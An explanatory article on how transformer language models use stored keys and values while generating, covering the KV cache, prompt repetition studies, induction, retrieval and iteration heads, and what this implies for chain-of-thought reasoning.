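# Do language models re-read their context while generating, and what does this show about chain-of-thought reasoning?

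## What happens inside a language model when it writes the next word?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A small program around the network picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this step produces the whole reply, including the long written reasoning that many current models put before their answers. People often ask whether the model goes back over the question and its own earlier steps as it writes this reasoning, the way a person rereads notes. The network does use the earlier text at every step. The disagreement is mostly about whether this counts as re-reading, which is hard to settle without knowing something about how the network works.

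Nearly all of these networks are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. GPT-3 and many later language models keep only the decoder.

### From text to vectors

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, and recorded the network's internal activity as it ran.

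A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Gemma, "state", "containing", "Dallas" and "is" are one token each, and a rarer word may take several. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has a learned list of numbers called an embedding, which is 2,560 numbers long in this model. The embedding of "Dallas" is the same wherever the word appears, so a transformer needs another way to represent word order. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values to each embedding based on the token's position.

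The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 96 in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each position as having one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in, so what an early layer contributes stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which is a small network that works on each position separately. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer.

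At the top of the grid, the model converts the vector in the last column into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. For the Dallas prompt, Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 92%.

The prompt never mentions Texas, so Zahedi and colleagues looked for where it appears in the grid. They used a lens, a method that translates a vector from the middle of the grid into words. Their lens estimates how a small change at a given layer shifts the final scores, averaged over many other texts. It ranks "Texas" high in the Dallas column from layer 6 on. In the last column, above "is", "Texas" enters the top five words at layer 23, three layers before "Austin". The model seems to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin within a single forward pass, without writing anything down in between.

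*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to very similar two-step routes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another small open model, and in Claude Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic. The two-step route isn't universal, though. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the country containing a given city, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as it would if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. They also studied only questions that Gemma answered correctly, which for American cities meant 25 out of 46.

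### Queries, keys and values

"Texas" is readable in the Dallas column long before it is readable in the last one, so something must carry it from one column to the other. Attention heads do this, and each layer has several running in parallel.

For every position, a head multiplies the running vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens within reach. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head brings over. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide for developers, illustrates this with the phrase "she sat by the river bank", where "river" pushes the meaning of "bank" towards water and away from money. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

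$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row. The product QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of query and key, computed by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Each key contains d_k numbers, and dividing the scores by √d_k keeps them from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from. Softmax then raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for that query.

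Suppose a head gives three earlier tokens scores of 2, 0 and 0 after scaling, leaving out the current token's own key for simplicity. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the three exponentials add up to about 9.39. The first token gets a weight of 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79, and the other two get about 0.11 each (the weights add up to one before rounding). If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 10), the head returns about (7.9, 2.1).

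A lookup therefore returns a blend. The two tokens with a score of zero still contribute about a tenth each, and under this formula no token within reach drops out completely. A token with a high weight adds little if its value vector is small, so ranking earlier tokens by attention weight alone can mislead. For this reason, Zahedi and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they trace where information came from.

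A single attention head would blur together the information it averaged, so Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads, each with queries and keys of 64 numbers. Different heads could then bring in different information from different places at the same time. The model combines the heads' outputs and adds the result to the running vector, which the feed-forward part then processes.

### Why earlier vectors never change

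Each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. The original transformer's decoder enforces this rule, called the causal mask, by setting the attention score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. The mask is needed because the network is trained to predict the next token at every position of a complete text at once, and without it the network could copy each next token from the text.

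Because of the mask, later tokens cannot change anything in the "Dallas" column. At the bottom of the grid, the vector for "Dallas" depends only on that token and its position. After the first layer, it also depends on the tokens before "Dallas", but not on any that come after. Each higher layer works only with vectors of this kind, so the same is true at every layer. Heads compute keys and values from the vectors in the column, so those don't change either.

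Zahedi and colleagues' viewer shows this in a running model. At layer 21 of the Dallas column, they replaced the component that their lens reads as "Texas" with the one for "California". The answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", with a probability of 89%, and the only cells that changed were in higher layers of the same column and of the columns to its right. Across 40 pairs of questions about American cities, the same kind of swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never did. These results are evidence that the model uses the "Texas" in the Dallas column to reach its answer, and they are much better evidence than a lens reading.

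A further experiment shows at which layer the information moves to the last column. It copied the city's cell from a run of the same question about Oakland into the Dallas run, one layer at a time. Up to layer 24, the copy changed the answer. From layer 25 on, it had no effect, but copying the cell above "is" did change the answer. By then, attention had already moved the information needed for the answer into the last column.

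Since earlier keys and values never change, there is no reason to compute them twice. The software that runs a model keeps them in a store called the KV cache, with a key and a value for each token at every layer. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how such software manages the store, give its size as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

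where the 2 stands for the key and the value. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, with two bytes for each number. That comes to 320 KiB for every token. A word that takes up a few bytes as text leaves some hundreds of thousands of bytes in the cache, and a prompt of 128,000 tokens or so takes about 40 GiB.

### Processing the prompt and writing the reply

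A model processes the text it receives differently from the text it writes, at least in the order of the work. In the first phase, which engineers call prefill, the whole prompt is available, so the network can process its tokens together in one forward pass or a few, filling the cache as it goes. The mask matters in this phase because later tokens are already present. *how does llm inference work*, a handbook page from the software company Modular, notes that the mask has no effect in the second phase, because the model writes one token at a time and no later tokens exist yet.

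That second phase, decoding, is the loop. The program picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "Austin", that token becomes a new column at the right edge of the grid, and the next forward pass computes only that column. At each layer, the new token gets its own query, key and value. Heads compare the query with all the keys in the cache and mix the stored values. The new key and value also join the cache. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) likewise describes the model as attending over the cached vectors "rather than recomputing those keys and values from the original tokens". When the model writes its tenth sentence, it is still using the vectors for "Dallas" that it computed before it started writing.

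Sebastian Raschka's *autoregressive text generation* explains that a language model must generate tokens one at a time, because it cannot start on a token before the previous one exists. Generation continues until the model produces a special end token or the reply reaches a maximum length.

A standard transformer therefore goes through its entire cache, at every layer, for each new token. Li and colleagues calculate that when a 70-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token prompt writes 32,000 more tokens, the hardware moves about 1.4 to 1.6 petabytes out of the cache. Since a model always consults earlier text while it reasons, the interesting cases are those where it draws heavily on particular earlier content at the moment that content is needed.

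A service can reuse a cache after a reply ends. In a chat, each new question is sent as a new prompt that contains the earlier questions and answers, as Glenn K. Lockwood notes in *prefix caching*, so the service can save work by loading the stored vectors for the part it has already processed. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI reuses stored vectors only if the whole opening stretch of the prompt matches. If one word near the start changes, the vectors for everything after it no longer apply, because each of them may depend on that word.

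### When the model writes out its reasoning

Everything so far applies to any text a model writes, including chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps before the answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained sample questions with only the final answers, the model answered 27. When the sample answers included worked steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, this kind of prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models tested. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the idea had a forerunner in a 2021 method named Scratchpad, a name that already suggests a person working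 on paper.

In 2022, users got models to write out reasoning steps by the way they phrased the prompt. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to produce these steps unasked. An early open example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its training rewarded correct final answers in a set format, and its replies grew longer as training went on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the model came to reconsider what it had already written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". To a human reader, this looks much like someone going back over their work.

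The reasoning steps enter the cache just as the prompt does. *Moment-KV* (2026) describes a single cache that holds M + T entries after a prompt of M tokens and a reply of T tokens, and the next token's query runs against all of them. Once the model has written and processed the 3 in the apple problem, that 3 has its own column, with keys and values at every layer. Heads can draw on it just as they can on the 23 in the question. However, this access may end with the turn. In the example conversation in OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, questions and answers carry over from one turn to the next, but reasoning tokens do not.

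OpenAI's documentation says that the stored vectors "let the model refer back to earlier tokens", but also that the cache holds only keys and values, not tokens. In the Dallas example, the information that moves from the city's column to the end of the prompt reflects "Texas", a word that appears nowhere in the text. It is therefore unclear whether this kind of lookup should be called re-reading.

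## Is looking up stored vectors the same as re-reading?

People mean at least four different things when they say that a language model re-reads its context:

- Lookup is attention's use of the stored vectors of earlier tokens.
- Selective return is lookup that concentrates on particular earlier content at the point where the model needs it, such as the 23 in the apple problem just before the subtraction.
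- Restating is writing earlier content out again, which creates new tokens with new vectors.
- Re-processing is running a text through the network again, so that the network computes new vectors for it.

Lookup is part of the model's design, so it doesn't need to be shown by experiment. Whether a model also restates earlier text or selectively returns to it depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it. Restating is easy to spot because it appears in the output, but selective return is harder to detect because lookup covers the whole cache anyway, and researchers have to find out which parts affected the result.

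A model can also fail to use a passage that it can look up. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Evidence Replay as LLM Harness for Long-Context Reasoning*, tested three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B) on eight sets of questions with prompts of about 128,000 tokens. They scored each token by how much attention it received from the last few tokens of the prompt, and the top 128 tokens accounted for roughly 50% to 80% of the total score. They then copied the sentences around the highest-scoring tokens back into the prompt, close to the question, and left the full text in place. Mean accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.30, although the models could already look up everything in the copies. The copied sentences got new vectors, so the gain could come from processing them again as well as from making them more prominent.

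Ordinary generation doesn't re-process earlier text, and re-processing it in place would gain nothing. If the software deleted the cache after every token and ran the whole text through the network again, the network would compute the same keys and values as before because of the causal mask, apart from tiny rounding differences. It would produce the same reply more slowly. The same reply can therefore come from processing the whole text again for each new token or from processing each token only once.

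Processing a text again produces different vectors only if the text is repeated later in the prompt. The network can then use the first copy, and anything between the two copies, when it computes vectors for the second.

### What lookup cannot do

Someone who rereads a page can reinterpret earlier words in light of later ones, but the network can't revise its stored vectors this way. In "The bank was steep and muddy", it computes the vectors for "bank" before it processes "steep", so they can't reflect that this is a river bank. The vectors for "muddy" can reflect the right meaning because they draw on both "bank" and "steep". Later columns of the grid can therefore hold a corrected interpretation of earlier text, but the earlier columns stay the same.

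Lookup also works in only one direction through the layers, because the keys and values in each layer come from the output of the layer below. A head in layer 10 can use what the first nine layers computed at an earlier token, but nothing that layer 10 or any higher layer computed there. In the Dallas example, "Texas" becomes readable in the Dallas column at layer 6, which leaves plenty of higher layers to move it to the end of the prompt. If getting from Dallas to Texas had taken 33 of the network's 34 layers, only the last layer could have used the result at later tokens.

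Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a small task in which this order of work is visible. At each position n, a transformer with two layers receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 0 or 1. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

If the switch is 0, the model should return x_n. If it is 1, the model should multiply each of the previous ten numbers by 10 and add up the sines of the results. To see how the trained model did this, Wu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's vectors. After layer 1, the vector at each position contained the sine for that position's own number, but not for any earlier number. After layer 2, it also contained information about the ten earlier sines. The model seems to compute each sine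 once, in layer 1, and look it up in layer 2 at later positions. If a sine were ready only after layer 2, no later position could look it up.

Information can get from the top of the grid back to the bottom only through the token that the model writes. The next column starts from that token's embedding, and the embedding of "Austin" is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 92% or 30%. Other results from the column may stay in the cache, but layers below the one that produced a result can't use it. In the apple problem, writing "3" makes the result of the subtraction available to every layer of the next forward pass, so the network can use all of its layers for the addition.

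### Giving a model the prompt twice

If it matters that the network can't revise stored vectors, repeating the prompt should help, and most when important text comes before the question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) includes a task designed to make this effect visible. The prompt is a list of 50 names followed by the question "What's the 25th name?"

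When the network processes "Paul Sanchez", nothing in the text so far indicates that a question about positions in the list will follow. By the time the question arrives, the vectors for all 50 names are final. A head in the last column can pick out the right name only if something in the stored keys marks it as the 25th. Token position isn't enough, because some names take more tokens than others. The network would need to have counted the names while processing the list.

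When the prompt is given twice, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first, as *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) points out. So the network already has the question in its cache when it processes the second list, and can use the question to identify the 25th name during that pass.

When asked to answer without reasoning first, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, found the right name 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. The counting explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not observe it because they used the models only through the companies' public interfaces.

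Leviathan and colleagues ran the same comparison in February and March 2025 on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used seven benchmarks. They ran three multiple-choice ones twice, once with the question first and once with the answer options first, which made ten tests per model. The second copy significantly improved results in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. Their threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

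Two of their other results fit the idea that the benefit comes from processing text with access to the question. The gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came before the question. With that order and only one copy of the prompt, the network computes the options' vectors without access to the question. Making the prompt just as long by adding periods didn't improve accuracy, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gains. However, three copies often did much better than two on the list tasks. Every token in the second copy can already attend to the whole prompt, so the third copy must help in some other way, perhaps by letting the network use vectors it computed with access to the question.

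Xu, Tao and colleagues had tried a similar method two years earlier in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), modeled on people's habit of rereading difficult questions. They gave the question, then the words "Read the question again:", then the question once more. In the second copy of a word problem, "tennis balls" near the beginning can draw on "How many" at the end of the first copy. An attention map from Llama 2 showed tokens in the second copy attending to words in the first copy that come later in the question.

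Their study covered 112 experiments on 14 datasets. With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, the second copy raised scores for direct answers by an average of 3.81 points in arithmetic, 2.51 in commonsense reasoning and 1.85 in symbolic tasks, such as tracking whether a coin is heads up. ChatGPT improved in 71% of its experiments, but its score on one set of algebra problems fell from 63.78% to 59.45%. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, a plain second copy raised ChatGPT's score from 78.77% to 79.38%, and adding "Read the question again:" raised it to 80.59%, so part of the effect may come from the instruction rather than the new vectors.

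Not every kind of repetition helps. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating questions neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets, HotPotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. As Leviathan and colleagues point out, that experiment repeated only the question. The passage containing the answer appeared once, so its vectors could not benefit from a second copy. A full copy of the prompt may not be necessary, however. The method in *PARTREP* (2026) appends only selected tokens from the prompt, after the phrase "Pay attention to these key tokens:", and in one comparison it raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.4%.

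### When the model reasons first

The gain from a second copy nearly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. Repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in the other 22. The researchers had expected this, because written reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. A model that does so makes its own second copy, with vectors computed after the question. With the 50 names, it could write out the list with a number beside each name.

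The older models in Xu and colleagues' study still benefited from a second copy of the question when they reasoned. With chain of thought, the second copy raised text-davinci-003's average scores by 2.22 points in arithmetic, 1.23 in commonsense reasoning and 5.25 in symbolic tasks. Llama 2 70B rose from 49.73% to 56.71% on GSM8K. Newer models may be better at restating what they need, but the two studies also used different prompts and benchmarks. Neither tested whether the gain returns when models are prevented from restating the question.

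Images offer another way to check the explanation. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, usually receive the image before the question, so they compute the image's vectors before they process the question. A model that produces only text can restate the question while reasoning, but it can't reproduce the image. If restating is what makes a second copy unnecessary, reasoning should remove the benefit of repeating text but not of repeating an image.

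Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found that gains from repeating only the text shrank when the prompt allowed reasoning, while gains from repeating both the image and the question stayed about the same. They also found that, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, placing the second image after a question about the colour of a player's bib shifted the attention of that image's tokens from the kicker and the ball towards that player.

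The improvements were small, though. Across 12 benchmarks, repeating the image and question added 0.8 points on average for nine open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. It added 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In some models, putting a blank image between two copies of the question also helped, so repeating the image can't account for all of the gain. Still, the contrast between text and images is the best evidence here that reasoning models get part of the benefit of re-processing by restating.

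### What the cache holds besides the text

Lookup seems weaker than re-reading in the ways described so far, but in one way it gives the model more, because stored vectors also contain results that appear nowhere in the text, like "Texas" in the Dallas column.

Information about one word can also end up in the vectors of its neighbours. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), researchers stopped the context tokens around a name from attending to it, so their vectors could no longer contain anything about the name. The position that writes the answer could still attend to every token, including the name. Even so, the model had trouble copying the name exactly, although it could still recover the general concept. In one case, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel" when asked for a person's name. Blocking the context tokens also reduced how much later positions attended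 to the name, which suggests that the model partly relies on the vectors around a name to find it.

Zhang and colleagues isolated this kind of stored information more completely. They added a block of tokens after the image and question, then prevented the answer position from attending to either, so it could use only the added block and the cue "Answer:". When the block was a second copy of the image, the models recovered 81% to 103% of the accuracy that the normal prompt adds over the cue alone. A block with no useful content of its own could also raise accuracy, by as much as 40.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Most of this gain disappeared when the block could not attend to the image and question, so the vectors of these meaningless tokens had evidently picked up information about both.

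### A word that the model didn't choose

Stored information can also affect what a model reports about its own earlier output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself (a "prefill"), using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

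To work this out, a model could look at the original sentence and judge afresh whether "bread" was a likely response, or it could use what it had already computed before the word appeared, when it was predicting its own reply. Lindsey notes that there are also intermediate possibilities, because attention can use vectors from any layer, ranging from those close to the original words to those close to a prediction.

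To test whether earlier vectors affected the answer, Lindsey changed them. He recorded the network's activity for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a vector that roughly stands for bread. He added this vector to the activity at the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of the word.

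Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. He compared the matching vector with no vector and with the vector for an unrelated word, to make sure that not just any disturbance would have the same effect. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Adding the vector after the prefill, at the tokens of the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in how often they disowned the word, and many other tested models showed a smaller drop.

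The words in the conversation were the same with and without the added vector, so a model judging only from the words should not have changed its answer. Lindsey takes the result as evidence that some models check an output against their earlier "intentions", his term for the network's predictions of its own reply. A more modest reading is that the added vector made the sentence seem to be about bread, so the word looked like a natural response. To check that the vector hadn't just overwritten the sentence, Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy it correctly, but a model could do that and still have a distorted representation of its topic. The finding matters here on either reading, because both involve stored vectors that contain more than the words. It doesn't show that models can generally report what happened inside them. Lindsey calls that ability highly unreliable and dependent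 on context, and models never encounter these added vectors in training.

### Work done early for later tokens

Since the network can't revise a stored vector, some work is useful only if the network does it in advance. A model that numbered every name in a list as it read them could give the 25th name without a second copy of the list. In Wu and colleagues' sine task, the sine of the current number doesn't help with the current answer, but computing it immediately makes the later sums much easier.

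They call this pre-caching and contrast it with breadcrumbs, where the network computes only what helps it predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. "Texas" in the Dallas column could be an example of either. It helps with the capital several tokens later, but "Dallas" is also often followed by "Texas", so representing the state could help predict the next word.

In ordinary training, an error at a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that contributed to it. This rewards preparing information in advance. To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues removed that part of the training signal, so that each position learned only from the error on its own prediction. The resulting model, which they call myopic, can still look up earlier vectors, but its training does not reward storing anything in them purely for later use.

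On the sine task, the myopic model did badly. When the switch was on 30% of the time, its error was 1.03, against 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.26 for a trivial model that always answers zero. The ordinary model prepared sines even when they would probably never be used. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, a given sine had about a 90% chance of going unused, yet the ordinary model's error was 0.096 on the same scale, against 1.10 for the myopic model.

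The result was different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, where lower is better, and the myopic one reached 3.40. A model whose stored keys and values they had set to zero reached only 5.33. Removing access to earlier tokens therefore raised the loss by 2.05, far more than the 0.12 from removing the training incentive to prepare for later tokens. In a model this small, most of the information that is useful for later tokens seems to be a by-product of predicting the next token.

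A second set of experiments used Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the advantage of pre-caching grew with model size. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and the passages were again only 64 tokens long, so these results don't show how much today's models prepare during long reasoning. How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before an output mostly concerned the next few tokens in one setting, but carried information about much later tokens in a task that required it.

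## Which attention heads fetch earlier text, and how do we know?

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 of them, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely how a few kinds of head fetch particular earlier text. Induction heads continue a pattern that has appeared before, retrieval heads copy facts out of a long prompt, and iteration heads fetch the next piece of input at each step of a written calculation.

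### Induction heads

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model tends to continue with "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write the general pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If B followed A earlier, B is likely to follow A when A appears again. Here, A is "cat" and B is "sat".

A head can't find the earlier "cat" and then step one token to the right. It brings back values from tokens whose keys match its query, so the key of "sat" must already show that "cat" came before it. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers manage this with two heads in different layers:

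1. When the network first processes "sat", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds information about "cat" to the running vector of "sat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for "sat" from that vector, so the key reflects "cat".
3. When the network reaches the second "cat", the induction head's query matches keys that reflect "cat". The best match is the key of "sat".
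4. The induction head brings over the value of "sat", which makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

If "cat" hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing. One-layer models don't have induction heads, because their keys depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer.

The network does half of this work when it first reads the text. The key it stores for "sat" already links that word to the one before it, so when the second "cat" arrives, the network needs only one lookup and doesn't have to go over the first sentence again.

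Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to write it. The tokens are random because in ordinary text a model could predict "sat" after "cat" without using the earlier text.

Olsson and colleagues also propose that looser versions of this mechanism, which match similar tokens and not just identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They use "in-context learning" to mean that models predict later text better the more text comes before it. They studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. They rate their evidence as causal for small models but mainly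 correlational for large ones.

Loose matching does occur in at least one large model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on a rhyming poem. At the end of a line finishing with "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". Its key reflected a line break after an "ee" sound, whereas a literal induction head's key would reflect a particular word. The head then copied the line break, as induction heads usually do.

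### Retrieval heads

Literal induction can't always find the answer to a question about a long document, because the question may not repeat the words just before the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy an answer from anywhere in the prompt. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle stated that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

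They gave each head a retrieval score:

$$\text{retrieval score of head } h=\frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Here |k| is the number of tokens in the needle and |g_h| is the number of those tokens that the head copies. A head counts as copying a token if the model writes that token while the head gives its highest attention weight to the same token in the needle. If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies nine of them, the score is 0.9.

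Wu and colleagues ran about 600 of these tests on each model, with 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of text and the needle at ten different depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, about 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% scored zero. Further training on long texts or on chat barely changed which heads were retrieval heads.

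A head with a high score might attend to "sandwich" while other heads supply the word. To test whether high-scoring heads matter, Wu and colleagues switched heads off, which the paper calls masking. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long prompts, accuracy was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads off and 94.7% with 20 random heads off. Performance fell below 50% once more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, were off.

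When fewer heads were switched off, the remaining weaker heads recovered part of the needle, and the model recommended Dolores Park on a sunny day but left out the sandwich. As more were switched off, it made up answers, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its sentences stayed fluent, so switching off these heads hadn't simply broken the model.

The remaining experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. On questions about recent news articles, which the model couldn't answer from memory, switching off 50 retrieval heads lowered its score by 9.2%, and switching off 100 lowered it by 23.1%. Switching off random heads made no significant difference.

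Wu and colleagues then compared direct answers with chain of thought on MMLU (mostly general knowledge), MuSiQue (questions that require several facts) and GSM8K (math word problems). Switching off retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered directly, but significantly lowered its performance when it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues think that direct answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has to keep retrieving details from the question.

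In one of their example problems, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, for a total of 540 metres. With 100 retrieval heads turned off, the model multiplied 6 sessions by 1 sprint by 60 metres and answered 360. In another problem, it changed the price of a pair of trousers from $22.50 to $22 and left out the price of the shoes.

This is good evidence that Mistral's written reasoning depends on fetching details from the question. The contrast with direct answers is weaker than it looks. On GSM8K, the model scored only about 2% to 3% without chain of thought, so switching off heads could barely lower its score. MMLU is a fairer comparison, since the model scored around 55% without reasoning and stayed close to that with heads switched off. But the model has to look up the question and the options to answer a multiple-choice question, so heads outside the retrieval group must be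 able to do that. A long answer also gives a damaged model more chances to make a mistake. Wu and colleagues say that retrieval heads also carry intermediate results from one step to the next, but both of their worked examples are about facts lost from the question.

### Iteration heads

A toy model shows more clearly how a transformer combines the question with its earlier steps. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. As their chain of thought, the models wrote a running result after every digit.

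The running result starts at 0. At each step, the new result is 0 if the previous result and the current digit are the same, and 1 if they differ. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the digits take positions 1 to 4 and a marker at position 5 shows that the input has ended (leaving out an opening token that names the task). The model then writes each result as follows:

1. The layer 1 head attends to the marker and brings its position, 5, into the current column.
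2. The network works out which digit is due by subtracting 5 from the current position and adding 1.
3. The layer 2 head forms a query that matches this position and fetches the digit there.
4. The feed-forward part of layer 2 combines the digit with the previous result.

| Step | Current position | Previous result | Position to fetch | Digit fetched | Result written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (the marker) | 0 (starting value) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
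| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last result is 1, which is correct because the input contains three 1s. Attention only has to fetch the digit, because the previous result is the token the model just wrote and is already in the current column when the forward pass starts.

Cabannes and colleagues tested this account and found that the attention pattern was practically the same whatever the digits were, so it depended only on position. When they removed every other attention route, the model remained perfectly accurate. When they removed either the layer 1 head's focus on the marker or the layer 2 head's focus on the due digit, accuracy fell to nearly random. They also retrained just the feed-forward part of layer 2 on parity, in a model previously trained only to copy its input. The model reached 100% accuracy,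 which fits the idea that the heads fetch information and the feed-forward part calculates.

This model attends to selected earlier text at every step, and each result it writes carries the state of the calculation back to the first layer. However, different mechanisms can produce the same written steps. A single-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity results, and it can't contain this two-layer circuit. Some smaller two-layer models attended only to every other position, where the stored vector contained both the digit at that position and the one before it.

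Cabannes and colleagues expect large models to develop similar circuits, but they tested only toy models on inputs of up to 32 tokens. Researchers have reported other kinds of heads in full-sized reasoning models. These include receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and heads that are active while the model writes its answer.

### What attention weights prove

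Much of this research starts from a map of attention weights, which shows how strongly a head attends to each earlier token. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such a map also shows what the model used.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied recurrent networks with a single layer of attention added, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes text one word at a time. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. They found that the agreement was generally weak, and that they could often shuffle the weights, or construct a very different set, with little effect on the prediction.

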